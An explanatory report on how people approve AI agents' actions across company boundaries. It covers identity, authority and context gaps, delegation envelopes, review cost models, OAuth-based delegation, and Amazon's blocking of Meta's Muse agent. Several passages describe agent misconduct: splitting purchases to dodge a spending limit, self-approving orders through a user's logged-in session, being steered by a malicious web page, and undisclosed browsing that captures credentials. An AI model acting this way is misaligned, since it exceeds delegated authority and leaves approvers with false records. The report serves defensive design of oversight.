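# Approving AI agent actions across organisations when the approver lacks full context

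## Why approval is harder when the request comes from another organisation

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan and take actions for someone else, such as placing orders or changing records. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for, who is responsible for what it does. A company can let an agent handle routine work alone but require a person's approval for costly or irreversible steps. That person, the approver, accepts or refuses a proposed action before it takes effect.

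Inside a single company, the approver usually knows whose agent is asking, can look up its limits and can phone someone to ask why. Approval is harder when the agent belongs to one company and its actions affect another. For example, a supplier's manager may have to agree to an order from a customer's agent, or a customer's finance lead may have to approve a purchase that affects the supplier's warehouse.

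Such dealings are still uncommon. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, drew on consultations with insurers, financial firms, online marketplaces and startups. It found that most commercial agents in mid-2026 either did internal work that staff or software could check, or handled narrow tasks for customers under strict limits. Purchasing has gone further than most fields. Agents from the firm Pactum already negotiate with suppliers for Walmart within set parameters, but people still negotiate for the suppliers.

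When an agent sends a request to another company, the organisation or system that receives it and decides whether to act on it is called the relying party. The agent's authority comes from the originating organisation, often through several steps. For example, a purchasing director authorises a planning agent, which passes part of the job to an ordering agent. This sequence is called a delegation chain. The ordering agent presents a token, a signed or secret piece of data, to show what it may do. To check a signature, the relying party needs the originating organisation's trust anchor, the key or certificate used to verify that organisation's signed statements.

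Much of this vocabulary follows Reece (2026). *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* explains why existing identity and permission systems work poorly when authority passes between agents in different companies, and it lists what a solution would have to do, without proposing one. Morgan Reece, a consultant, wrote it as an individual Internet-Draft, the working-paper format of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet. The draft has no publication stream in the IETF's tracker, and Reece seeks only informational status for it. The version of 31 August 2026 expires on 4 March 2027, and under the IETF's terms others should cite it only as work in progress. Reece also maintains an implementation of the draft's ten requirements, and so has an interest in the claim that no widely deployed mechanism meets the need.

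### An invented order

In an invented example, a manufacturer's production line has stopped because a part is missing. Its purchasing agent orders 400 of the parts from a supplier at $46 each, for $18,400, plus a $2,900 rush fee, which brings the total to $21,300. The agent may spend up to $20,000 without asking anyone. The parts alone are within that limit, but the fee puts the order $1,300 over it, so the manufacturer's finance lead has to approve the order.

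The supplier can ship in time only by taking parts from stock reserved for another customer, and that decision belongs to the supplier's manager. The order therefore needs two approvers, each with about half the facts. The finance lead can see the stopped line and the spending limit but not the supplier's stock, so can't know that a third company will have to wait. The manager can see the reservation and that a customer is offering $2,900 for speed, but without seeing the stopped line or the limit, can't tell whether the request comes from an emergency or careless planning.

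### The same order inside one company

Suppose instead that the factory and the parts depot belong to the same company, which charges its own departments for stock. The purchasing agent sends the depot the same request. The depot's system looks up the agent in the company's login system, which lists the agent and the department that runs it. The depot's system then applies the $20,000 limit in the company's purchasing policy and holds the order for the finance lead. The finance lead opens the shared logs and sees that the line has stopped and that the depot had set these parts aside for another plant. The finance lead calls the depot manager to find out whether the other plant can wait, and then approves the order with a fair idea of what will follow.

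Existing technology works reasonably well when an agent stays within one organisation. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a whitepaper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops online identity standards, gives the example of an employee's AI assistant that queries the customer database, updates a project tracker and searches an internal knowledge base. A shared identity provider, consistent permission rules and central management of consent are enough to secure it. The gaps appear when the same assistant also needs an outside firm's market data, or hands work to an agent in a different security domain. Even within one organisation, South notes, many systems record an agent's action exactly as they would record the user's own, so a finance lead reading the log might be unable to tell whether a colleague or an agent placed an order.

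Now put the depot under separate ownership and take these supports away one at a time.

The first difficulty is that the two companies share no login system. The supplier's computers have no entry for the manufacturer's agent, only a name in a message and perhaps a signature they cannot check. Some identity schemes verify software by inspecting the machines it runs on, which does not work for a company that cannot see those machines. Obtaining the manufacturer's trust anchor, the key used to check its signatures, helps, but someone still has to establish that the key belongs to the real manufacturer rather than to a stranger using its name.

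Without a shared policy, the supplier cannot read or enforce the $20,000 limit. Its own rules concern credit, prices and stock, so if the agent skipped the finance lead and sent the order, the supplier's checks might not stop it. Reid and colleagues point out that even in a structured message, a field labelled "authorised" may mean one thing to the sender and another to the receiver. The manufacturer might use it to mean that its agent has permission to place the order, while the supplier takes it to mean that a person has agreed to pay.

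The logs are also split between organisations. Reece observes that no single organisation sees the entire delegation chain when it crosses a company boundary. Reid and colleagues use "cross-organisational opacity" for the wider problem that each side keeps its own logs, identity records and monitoring, which are not linked by default. The reason for the rush is in the manufacturer's log and the reservation is in the supplier's, so somebody will have to combine the two if the other customer complains.

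The finance lead can still call the supplier, but the person who answers works for another company with different interests. A supplier that learns the buyer's production line has stopped and that it urgently needs parts has reason to ask for a larger rush fee. A manager at the supplier who admits that the parts were promised elsewhere reveals another customer's dealings and makes the supplier look less reliable. Some of the context is therefore missing because one side has a sensible reason to withhold it, and a better connection between the two companies' computers would not by itself reveal it.

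Approved actions are also harder to reverse across organisations. Inside one company, head office can order 400 parts returned to the depot. But once an agent has made a commitment to another organisation, Reid and colleagues note, its own organisation cannot reverse it alone. Reversal depends on the other side's cooperation, the dispute terms of a contract, or the law, all of which are much slower than an agent. The decision to approve therefore matters more, and it is also the decision for which the approver has the least information.

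### Identity, authority and context

When a request comes from another organisation, the approver faces three gaps in knowledge. The identity gap concerns which agent is asking and on whose behalf. The authority gap concerns what that agent is allowed to do. The context gap concerns why the action is needed and what effects it will have.

Closing one of these gaps leaves the others open. The supplier could be certain that the agent belongs to the manufacturer without knowing that its spending limit is $20,000. After the finance lead approves the purchase, the supplier could receive proof that the agent may spend $21,300 and still know nothing about the production line.

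Technical work on agents has concentrated on identity and authority. South's central question for any service is whether this agent may take this action, for this principal, at this time. Reece asks which software is acting, what authority it holds, who delegated that authority and through how many intermediaries, and which human ultimately stands behind it. Reece also asks whether a relying party elsewhere can establish all this without contacting the originating organisation at the moment of the request. Neither set of questions covers the reason for the action. Reece says the draft does not address whether an agent reasons correctly or whether it misuses authority it legitimately holds.

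Research on usable security has long documented that asking people to approve what they cannot fully evaluate works poorly. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), a paper on designing approval for agents, adds that the information needed to judge an agent's action may lie outside the action, a difficulty particular to agents. The paper draws on contextual integrity, Nissenbaum's 2004 account of privacy, in which whether an information flow is appropriate depends on its context, not just on the data or the recipient. Similarly, shipping 400 parts harms nobody if they come from free stock, but may break a promise if they come from reserved stock.

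A valid signature does not supply the missing context. Suppose the supplier verifies the manufacturer's signature on the order. The signature covers the order's text, which specifies 400 parts, a price and a rush fee. The text would be the same, and the signature still valid, if the supplier had ten thousand spare parts on the shelf, so the manager cannot learn from the check whether there are parts to spare. The finance lead has the same problem, because a signed quotation from the supplier would verify whether or not another customer was about to lose its parts.

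The manufacturer could add the missing facts to its message and sign them too, for example by stating that its line has stopped. This would give the manager a reason to weigh and someone to hold responsible if the reason turned out to be false. But the signature would establish only who made the statement and that nobody had altered it since. The manager still could not see the factory to check whether the line had stopped. Reece accepts a similar limit on the approver's side, where cryptographic evidence can establish which presentation of an action an approval refers to but cannot by itself prove what the human perceived or understood.

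Conversely, a good explanation can be mistaken for permission. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, argues that contextual information can guide an agent's actions without carrying authority to change its permissions. For example, an agent with permission to send a file to a colleague may properly look up the address in a directory. But if a retrieved document asks the agent to copy in Bob as well, that is a proposal to disclose the file to someone new, and it needs separate authority. By the same reasoning, the stopped production line may be an excellent reason to spend $21,300, but it does not raise the agent's spending limit.

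### What an approver can assume

The size of the gaps depends on what the two sides already share. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum common governance that binds any two interacting agents. The tiers mainly concern agents dealing with other agents rather than with humans, but the amount of shared governance also limits what a human approver can take for granted.

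Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent involved, as in the version of the order with an internal depot. The approver trusts the agent because their own employer put it to work. They can assume that someone in the company has the power to inspect the agent, change its permissions or stop it, even if nobody has yet done so.

In federated governance, several organisations deploy agents under agreed rules, which they negotiate among themselves or accept from a mediating party such as a marketplace. The agreement sets out obligations, liability and how disputes are handled, and shared technical systems may supply common message formats and identity checks. Reid and colleagues compare this with a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which is routine even though it involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, because a common framework covers both. If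 the manufacturer and the supplier have a standing purchase agreement, the supplier's manager may be able to rely on it to assume that the agent belongs to a known customer, that the agreed terms cover rush orders, and that a procedure exists for mistakes. The reliability of each assumption depends on the clause or system behind it. The manager still can't see the production line unless the agreement provides for that, so shared rules are likely to help more with identity and authority than with context.

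In an open environment, no common framework exists. Strangers start from distrust, and trust is either "verified or absent". An approver may not know which principal an agent serves, or even whether the other party is an AI agent. If the order for 400 parts came from an unknown agent through a public website, the supplier's manager could rely only on what the supplier had checked itself, such as whether the money had arrived. Reid and colleagues advise treating any such counterparty as a possible adversary, however cooperative it seems. Voluntary standards for identity and reputation could help, but Reid and colleagues consider the infrastructure for them largely immature.

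Company names are an unreliable guide to the tier. Reid and colleagues use "organisation" for any unit with its own governing authority, down to a single team, so two divisions of one firm with separate systems and rival budgets can face a boundary much like the one between manufacturer and supplier. A company can also change tier without deciding to, because a service built for human customers starts dealing with an outside agent as soon as one customer uses one. A supplier's manager who has handled orders from the same purchasing clerk for years may now be answering the clerk's agent, and the order form may look the same as before.

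## Choosing which actions need approval and who gives it

Before the manufacturer's purchasing agent orders the missing part, it looks up the part number, asks several suppliers for prices and drafts an order. The manufacturer must decide beforehand which of these actions need a person's approval. If they all did, the finance lead would spend the morning approving price enquiries while the production line stood still. Without any approvals, the agent could commit the company to anything its access allowed. The supplier must make the same decision about orders from other companies' agents.

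### Four tests for requiring approval

One test is whether anyone can undo the action. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, and can reschedule them after a mistake, with one that emails people outside the company. Actions that create obligations, such as signing a contract or making a sale, are also hard to reverse. By this test, the agent can ask for prices without approval, but placing the order may need it. Companies can make some actions easier to undo. Reid and colleagues suggest a clearance period, a wait before a transaction becomes final, during which a principal can step in. If the supplier held the parts until that period ended, though, the manufacturer would lose more hours of production.

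Whether an action needs approval also depends on the size of the possible loss. Companies usually set a spending limit because software can check it easily, but price is only a rough guide to loss. The manufacturer might recover most of the money from an unwanted order by reselling the parts. An agent that emails a customer list to the wrong company spends nothing and may do far more damage.

A spending limit also doesn't account for who bears the loss. If the supplier had charged $1,500 for the rush instead of $2,900, the total would have been $19,900 and nobody at the manufacturer would have looked at the order, but the other customer would still have had to wait for its parts. The supplier can cover this case with its own rule that any order drawing on reserved stock goes to the manager, whatever the price.

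Finally, approval helps only if the approver has or can get facts that the agent's rules don't already take into account. If the finance lead has only the agent's summary, approval only adds a delay and a record of who approved the order. The company would do better to ask someone who knows more, or to hold the order until those facts are available.

IMDA includes the case of Dayos, an automation firm in Singapore that applied similar tests to its own IT support. Dayos scored each type of support ticket by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. For about 60% of tickets, such as password resets, the agent proposes a fix, the user confirms it, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, such as repairs to the links between two systems, the agent writes up a diagnosis and an engineer must approve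 the fix. The agent doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. All of this happened inside one company, so Dayos didn't have to consider whether an outsider would bear the loss.

### Five places to put the approver

The obvious approver is someone on the principal's side, such as the finance lead, who knows the budget, can find out whether the line has really stopped, and works for the company that will pay. But the finance lead can't see the supplier's reserved stock and has little reason to look for a problem that will affect a stranger.

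An approver at the receiving organisation fills that gap. The supplier's manager can see the reservation and refuse the order, even if everyone at the manufacturer wants it. But the manager can't tell whether the agent has exceeded its spending limit, and has a reason not to question the order closely because the supplier earns $2,900 from it. Reviewing every incoming order would also make the supplier pay to catch its customers' mistakes.

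Both can approve, each answering only for what they can see. The finance lead approves spending $21,300, and the manager approves releasing the reserved parts. This suits the example best because each person gets a question they can answer. However, the order has to clear two queues. If each person wrongly refuses one good order in a hundred, independently of the other, together they stop almost two in a hundred. Each may also rely on the other's judgment. The finance lead may assume that a supplier wouldn't offer parts it couldn't spare, while the manager may assume that a customer paying a rush fee has thought about it. Writing down what each approval covers would help. Reid and colleagues propose that both sides' agents issue a structured acknowledgement of the terms before committing, which would give each principal the same list to check.

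A neutral third party, such as a marketplace operator, could in principle see confidential records from both companies. It could confirm that the line had stopped without telling the supplier how desperate the buyer was, and check the reservation without naming the other customer. This is attractive when the companies have opposed interests and a lot at stake. But the third party needs to be paid, knows neither business well and adds another place where records can leak. For one urgent $21,300 order, it would probably be too slow unless the companies already traded through it.

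People can also approve rules in advance instead of approving each order. The manufacturer might let its agent spend up to $25,000 with three named suppliers when a production line has stopped. The supplier might release reserved parts automatically if the customer who reserved them doesn't need them for another ten days. The two companies can agree on such rules calmly, with the right people present, and software can apply them in seconds. Signed payment mandates apply the same idea to purchases that an agent makes later.

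Rules approved in advance can become outdated when circumstances change. In a hypothetical example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer cuts an agent's limit from $20,000 to $10,000 partway through a negotiation. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new one. In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) propose treating delegation as a contract whose conditions the system checks whenever the agent acts. This would catch the lowered limit, but not a rule that had become unwise without anyone changing it.

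The manufacturer and supplier could sensibly decide routine orders by rules agreed in advance and send exceptions to both approvers. The two companies would then have to define an exception precisely enough for software to recognise one.

### Delegation envelopes

Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, offer such a definition. They use "delegation envelope" for the set of actions that an agent may take without asking. Inside the envelope the agent acts, at its edge the agent asks, and outside it the agent escalates the matter to someone with authority or abstains. In symbols:

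Dₜ(Kₜ) = {a ∈ Aₜ : σₜ(a) ∧ εₜ(a) ∧ πₜ(a) ∧ ιₜ(a)}

Aₜ is the set of actions open to the agent at time t, and Kₜ is the task's written terms. An action a is in the envelope Dₜ only if it meets all four conditions (∧ means "and"): it fits the task as specified (σ), rests on permitted and current evidence (ε), follows the permitted method (π), and is one the agent has the institution's authority to take (ι).

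The parts order is for the missing part. Suppose also that the price comes from today's quotation and that the agent compared approved suppliers first. The agent still needs the finance lead's approval, because $21,300 is over the spending limit and the agent can act alone only when an order meets every condition.

The formula doesn't define which actions are near the edge, because it only covers whether an action belongs to a set. In Armesto and Kolb's example, an agent rebooking a domestic flight may hold a fare that costs up to $200 more, but should ask about an increase close to that cap. Someone has to decide what counts as close, and the manufacturer might tell its agent to start asking at $19,000.

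Software often has to estimate whether the four conditions hold, so a second version of the formula allows an action only if the probability that they all hold is at least α(R(a)), where R(a) is the action's severity and α is a threshold that never falls as severity rises. An agent that is 95% sure of a part number might order one part at $46 on its own but ask before ordering 400. This works only if the agent's stated confidence is accurate, and Reid and colleagues list misstated confidence among the common faults of language models.

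Steps that are each inside the envelope can still add up to something the company forbids. The agent could order the parts for $18,400 and then buy rush delivery for $2,900. Each purchase would be under $20,000, but the total would be $21,300. Armesto and Kolb add a condition on the whole sequence, which can cover cumulative risk and duties that two different people must perform. The manufacturer would use it to count linked purchases as one.

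An envelope built from the manufacturer's terms doesn't cover the supplier's promises to other customers, so the supplier needs its own envelope. An order should go through without a person's approval only if it falls inside both. It is still unclear whether envelopes reduce mistakes in practice. Armesto and Kolb propose a conceptual framework and benchmarks but report no experiments. Both are executives at Taller Technologies, which develops software they cite as an illustration of the framework.

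### What a review is worth

Reviews take time, and reviewers sometimes refuse good requests. A simple formula sets these costs against the losses that a review prevents:

Net value of review = p·d·L − (1 − p)·f·V − c

Here p is the chance that the request is wrong, d is the chance that the approver catches a wrong request, and L is the loss if nobody catches it. f is the chance that the approver refuses a good request, and V is the loss from that refusal. c is the loss from the review itself, including delay.

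The figures below are illustrative and assume that 2% of such requests are wrong (p = 0.02), a wrong order loses the full $21,300, refusing a good one costs $5,000, and each review costs $65. The informed approver catches 60% of wrong requests and refuses 1% of good ones. The uninformed approver catches 10% and refuses 5%.

| Approver | Expected loss avoided | Expected cost of wrong refusals | Cost of review | Net value |
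|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed (d = 0.6, f = 0.01) | $255.60 | $49.00 | $65.00 | +$141.60 |
| Uninformed (d = 0.1, f = 0.05) | $42.60 | $245.00 | $65.00 | −$267.40 |

On these assumptions, requiring approval from the uninformed approver is worse than requiring no approval. Most of the loss comes from the approver refusing good orders, which costs far more than the $65 review.

The same figures can help set a spending limit. With everything else unchanged, the informed approver's review is worth its cost once the possible loss exceeds $9,500, and the uninformed approver's once it exceeds $155,000. The manufacturer's $20,000 limit is therefore too high for the informed approver and much too low for the uninformed one, and the manufacturer can't set a good limit without knowing who will review.

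The result is also sensitive to V. If refusing the order kept the line down for another day and cost $50,000, even the informed approver's review would have a net value of −$299.40. This is a reason to let approvers ask a question or change the order instead of only accepting or refusing it.

The chance that a request is wrong (p) and the chance that the approver will notice (d) are the hardest inputs to estimate. A company's records contain only the mistakes that somebody found, so they understate p, and an upgrade to the agent's model can change p suddenly. Estimating d requires tests in which the company already knows which requests are wrong. The cost of refusals is also hard to estimate, because few companies find out what a refused order would have achieved. L is easier to estimate if the manufacturer counts only its own financial losses, but that leaves out the harm to the customer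 whose parts were taken. The formula also uses averages, which are a poor guide to a rare mistake that could ruin the company.

### Evidence from software changes

Many software companies require a change advisory board, a committee from outside the team that wrote the code, to approve changes before they go live. DORA, a research programme now run by Google, surveys people who work in software and looks for correlations between how their organisations operate and how well they deliver. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* reports that, in 2019, organisations that required approval from an outside board or a senior manager tended to deliver more slowly. The researchers found no evidence that more formal outside review was associated with fewer failed changes. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* reports that organisations with formal external approval were 2.6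 times more likely to be low performers.

*Accelerate*, a 2018 book by Forsgren, Humble and Kim from the same research programme, had already reported this pattern. In a passage reproduced in sysdesign-wiki's *External approval ineffectiveness*, they found that external approvals were correlated with longer lead times, less frequent releases and slower recovery from failures, but not with the share of changes that failed. They concluded that approval by an outside body was "worse than having no change approval process at all".

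High Scalability's *The Swedbank Outage shows that Change Controls don't work* (2023) cites a review by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority of about a million changes to live systems. Boards approved more than 90% of major changes, and some firms rejected none in 2019. A high approval rate doesn't prove that the reviews were useless, because teams may hold back weak proposals when they know that a board will look at them. But the firms that rejected nothing didn't catch any mistakes by refusing changes.

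Surveys like DORA's can't establish that outside approval caused the poor results. DORA notes that organisations often respond to unstable systems by adding approvals, so the instability may have come first. Old systems or strict regulation could also produce both heavy approval and slow delivery. The data come from people describing their own workplaces, and DORA's summary doesn't give the sample size or the effect size. Forrester's *The New Change Management*, which draws on separate research, found no correlation between sending every change to a board and availability, business results or failure rate, but it did find a strong correlation between effective change management and better availability.

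These findings apply only partly to agents. "External" here usually means another department of the same company, and a team can often reverse a bad software change, while the supplier can't easily recall 400 parts. But DORA's explanation that people far removed from a change may not understand its implications does apply. DORA recommends review by a peer who knows the work, which still satisfies rules that someone other than the author must approve. In the parts order, the person who knows the stock best works for the other company. The evidence is therefore a stronger argument against using a remote third party, or asking the finance lead to judge the stock, than against approval by the supplier's manager.

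### When the named approver is not the one who decides

The person who formally approves an action may have little say in the decision. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (Shariff, 2026) distinguishes an organisation's documented authority from the authority people actually exercise. The manufacturer's policy may name the finance lead, who in practice approves whatever the production director wants. At the supplier, the manager may control the reserved stock on paper while a sales director decides which customers can wait. An agent that follows the organisation chart will get a valid approval from someone who has not really considered the request.

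Shariff also argues that agents move power towards whoever sets their objectives and permissions. By the time the finance lead sees the order, the agent has chosen the supplier, the quantity and the rush delivery. Whoever told the agent to put speed before cost and whoever set the limit at $20,000 have already made much of the decision. If the finance lead can only accept or refuse the order, they decide less than the policy suggests.

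Shariff proposes measuring the gap between documented and practised authority by comparing decision logs with the official rules, mapping who influences whom, and conducting structured interviews with staff. Shariff has not validated the resulting score and says a pilot is planned but has not yet been run. A simpler option for a company about to automate an approval is to look at a few past orders and ask who made the decision on each.

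### What official guidance asks for

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them while they run, and not only afterwards, according to agentliability-eu's *EU AI Act Article 14 human oversight deployer requirements*, an unofficial guide. According to the same guide, Article 26(2) requires companies that use these systems to name overseers with documented competence, authority and a route for escalation. On this reading, the two articles require capable oversight but do not require a person to approve every action.

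The guide's deadline of 2 August 2026 is out of date because amendments to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the high-risk deadlines have moved to 2027 and 2028. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendments, puts the delay at 16 months for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and 12 months for products under Annex I, a list of EU product-safety laws. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. An agent that orders spare parts would probably not count as high-risk. If it did, the staffing duty would fall on the company using it, so the manufacturer couldn't safely rely on the supplier's manager to provide its oversight.

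Singapore's framework is voluntary and deals with approval more directly. In version 1.5, published in May 2026 and updated on 5 June, IMDA recommends that organisations define checkpoints at which an agent must have a person's approval. It suggests four kinds:

- high-stakes actions, including those that may create legal liability
- irreversible actions, such as deleting data permanently, sending communications or making payments
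- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
- limits that users set for themselves, such as a maximum purchase price

IMDA leaves organisations room to choose a threshold for payments. Read literally, the second item would require a person to approve every payment, but elsewhere IMDA describes agents that need approval only for payments above a set amount. It also advises keeping requests short while making the risk clear, and letting approvers edit a complex plan before it goes ahead. For high-risk actions, the organisation can require approvers to give written reasons.

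IMDA recommends blocking an action by default when the approver is unreachable, or when an agent attempts something new that no approval policy covers. The manufacturer's line would then stay down while the finance lead is on a plane, unless the company has named a deputy. IMDA writes for organisations that deploy agents, but a supplier receiving their orders could adopt the same default for requests its own rules don't cover.

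## Checking which agent is asking and whom it acts for

Before the supplier's manager considers releasing reserved parts, the supplier has to work out who wants them. Anyone can type a name into an order, so the supplier needs to know which software is calling, which organisation runs it, which person it is acting for, and whether the caller has the cryptographic key it claims to hold.

Confirming one part of an agent's identity or authority doesn't confirm the rest. The manufacturer's real agent may still be working for a clerk who left last month, and a thief with a copied token can appear to be the right software acting for the right company and person. South separates authenticating the agent from authenticating its user and recording what that user meant to delegate. A supplier that checks only the user can't distinguish that user from a program running under their login, and one that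 checks only the agent can't tell whose order it has received.

The supplier can't inspect the manufacturer's machines to see which software is calling, so it has to accept the manufacturer's statement that a key belongs to its purchasing agent and hope that nobody has given the key to another program.

### Proving control of a key

Many tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. An attacker who copies one from a badly protected log can use it to order parts. Reece therefore requires proof of possession, which lets the recipient confirm that the caller controls the key the token is tied to.

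The agent has a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may see. The manufacturer's login server puts a fingerprint of the public key into the agent's token and signs the token. When the agent sends its order, it also signs a short new message with the private key. The supplier verifies the manufacturer's signature on the token, checks that the fingerprint matches the public key, and uses that public key to verify the agent's signature. A thief who has only the token can't produce the agent's signature.

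The message has to be new each time, or the thief could copy it too. In DPoP, a 2023 IETF standard for web requests, the message includes the request's address, the time and a unique identifier, so the supplier can reject a repeat or a copy meant for another site. DPoP doesn't protect the body of the request, so the agent must also sign the quantity and price to protect them.

Someone who takes over the agent's server can use the key without copying it, and an agent tricked by a malicious web page will sign the resulting order with its own key. A fraudster can also hold a valid key. Proof of possession shows only that the caller holds the key, so the supplier still has to find out who the keyholder is.

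### When the companies already have a relationship

If the supplier already has an account for the manufacturer and has stored the manufacturer's trust anchor, the usual methods build on OAuth, a family of standards that let one service use another with limited access and without the user's password. AI agents increasingly use OAuth too. According to South, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the leading standard for connecting AI models to outside tools, originally had no authentication, and its community has since settled on OAuth 2.1.

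One building block is token exchange, which the IETF standardised in 2020 as RFC 8693. It lets an agent swap the token it has for one that suits the next service:

1. The manufacturer's purchasing director signs in, and the agent receives a token that identifies the director.
2. The agent sends this token to the company's login server, names the service it wants to reach, and can add a second token that identifies the agent itself.
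3. The server checks the tokens and applies the company's rules.
4. If the rules allow it, the server issues a new token for that service.

The new token can identify the director as the person represented and the agent as the one acting, which RFC 8693 calls delegation. The standard also allows impersonation, in which the token identifies only the director, so the receiving service cannot tell from it that an agent is involved. A supplier that wants to know when it is dealing with software has to insist on delegation. South recommends that delegation generally replace impersonation.

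If a planning agent passed the job to an ordering agent, the token can list both. But RFC 8693 requires the receiver to base access decisions only on the person represented and the current agent, and to treat earlier agents as background information. Reece also objects that token exchange doesn't let an outside relying party verify that the person represented stayed the same at every step.

Token exchange alone doesn't get the agent into the supplier's systems, which normally accept only tokens from the supplier's own authorisation server. Identity chaining, another IETF design, adds a second swap. If the manufacturer allows its agent to approach the supplier, the manufacturer's server issues a short-lived signed grant addressed to the supplier's server, and the agent takes it there. The supplier's server verifies the grant with the manufacturer's trust anchor, matches the director to a customer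 account, and issues its own token with the permissions the supplier has chosen. The agent uses that token to place the order.

The Identity Assertion Authorization Grant is a version of identity chaining for the common case where a company's staff already use their work login to sign in to another firm's service. The identity company Okta markets it as Cross App Access, and MCP's enterprise authorisation extension uses it. Suppose the manufacturer's staff sign in to the supplier's ordering portal this way. The director signs in to the purchasing agent with the same work login, and the agent asks the manufacturer's identity provider, the system behind that login, for a grant to use the portal. The identity provider issues the grant only if an administrator has allowed this connection. The agent then exchanges the grant for a token at the supplier's authorisation server.

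| Party | What it sees | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing director | The sign-in to the agent, but usually no separate consent screen for the portal | What task to give the agent |
| Manufacturer's administrator | Which agents connect to which outside services | Which connections to allow, and for which staff |
| Manufacturer's identity provider | The director's login, the agent and the portal requested, but not the order | Whether the administrator's rules permit a grant |
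| Supplier's authorisation server | A signed grant identifying the director, the agent and the manufacturer | Whether to accept the grant and how much access to give |
| Supplier's portal | A token from its own authorisation server, and the order | Whether to accept the order |

This arrangement lets the administrator see and cut off connections in one place, but it also removes the consent screen where the director might have noticed the agent connecting to something unexpected. The administrator may approve a connection months before anyone places an order through it, so the supplier shouldn't treat the grant as a person's approval of the $21,300 purchase.

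The director's identity can still get lost after the agent reaches the supplier's portal. If the supplier offers the portal through an MCP server, that server may have to call a separate warehouse system to reserve the parts. South notes that MCP hasn't fully standardised how the server authenticates itself for this step, and that developers often write their own solutions. With a careless solution, the warehouse could record that the portal reserved 400 parts but not whose agent asked for them.

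### When the companies are strangers

The supplier may never have heard of the manufacturer. Reece divides this problem into acquisition, which means getting a trust anchor for the unknown company, and binding, which means establishing that the anchor belongs to the real company.

The manufacturer could publish its public key at a standard address on its website, and the supplier's software could fetch it in a fraction of a second without any earlier agreement between the two companies. But a fraudster can register a web address one letter away from the manufacturer's and publish a key there just as easily. The fraudster's orders would then pass every signature check. An ordinary website certificate wouldn't expose the fraud, because it usually shows only that its holder controls the web address.

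The supplier could ask for a certificate from an authority that checks company records. To verify it, the supplier needs the authority's key and a reason to believe that the key belongs to a careful authority. A further certificate for the authority would raise the same question about its signer. At some point the supplier has to accept a key for a reason other than a signature. For example, an employee might have rung the manufacturer on a number from the company register, or the supplier might trust the firm that put the authority's key into its software. Reece therefore concludes that no mechanism can remove the initial act of trust, although common infrastructure can reduce it.

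How much checking is enough depends on what could go wrong. If the stranger has paid in advance for a single $46 part, the supplier may not care who the buyer is. It should check carefully before sending $18,400 worth of parts on credit, particularly if it has to take them from another customer.

The supplier needs to do this work only once for each company. When the manufacturer replaces its key, it can sign the new key with the old one and keep a linked history of the changes, so that the supplier can follow the company from key to key. Reece describes this as spreading the effort of first contact over later dealings. But if the supplier accepted a fraudster's key at the start, the history will connect each new key to the same fraudster. A thief who steals the manufacturer's current key could also use it to sign a replacement.

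MCP has shown how easily software can skip binding. To let large numbers of agents and services connect, it relied on Dynamic Client Registration, which lets any program register with a server and receive credentials. South calls this a critical security flaw when registration is open to the public, because it fills the server with anonymous clients. The supplier could recognise such an agent when it returned, but would know no more than before about who ran it.

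### When an agent uses its user's login

All these methods depend on the agent presenting its own credentials. Many agents can instead open a browser and use a website as their user would, with the user's password or logged-in session. South warns that agents that operate a browser or computer screen bypass the controls companies have built into their programming interfaces. Such access, which falls outside the authority delegated to the agent, is called ambient authority.

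If the purchasing agent logs in to the supplier's portal with the director's password, the portal records the order as the director's, just as it would if the director had typed it by hand. The supplier might guess from the typing speed or the path through the site that an agent placed the order, but it can't tell from the login.

This also undermines any later claim that a person approved the order. Suppose the portal holds large orders until the finance lead clicks "approve", and the agent can also access the finance lead's logged-in session. The agent could place the order as the director and approve it as the finance lead. The supplier's records would show two people and a proper approval, even if neither person was involved. A digital signature wouldn't help if the agent could use the signing key. Reece states that when an agent runs with its principal's own credentials, no record can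 establish that the approver was someone other than the agent.

The same problem arises when an agent has the director's password as well as properly delegated authority. The supplier can verify the agent's token and still not know whether the agent used the token or the password for a particular action. Reece advises a checker that can't rule out such other routes to report the broader question as undecided, even when the token is valid.

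Either company can stop the agent from using a person's login. The manufacturer can run the agent on a system that holds none of its users' passwords or sessions, but the supplier can't see whether it has done so. The supplier can refuse agents that use a person's login, but it first has to recognise them.

### Amazon's block on Muse

Amazon ran into this problem in September 2026 with Muse, a personal AI agent that Meta had released in the United States on 8 September. The Paypers' *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent over shopping access* (2026) says that Muse connects to a service through its public programming interface if there is one, and otherwise uses the service's website through a browser. It shopped on Amazon through the browser. Bishop (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* that on 20 September Amazon began showing Muse's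 users a notice that an unauthorised AI agent was violating Amazon's Conditions of Use.

Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (2026) lists Amazon's three reasons for blocking Meta's AI agent, Muse. Meta had not told Amazon that Muse would use its store, Muse didn't identify itself while browsing, and it appeared to capture and store customers' credentials. Muse could also reach account pages and order histories, and Amazon objected to an "undisclosed third party moving through customer accounts" (SC Media, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its marketplace*). Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from Muse, arguing that apps that buy from other businesses should operate openly and accept a business's decision not to take part.

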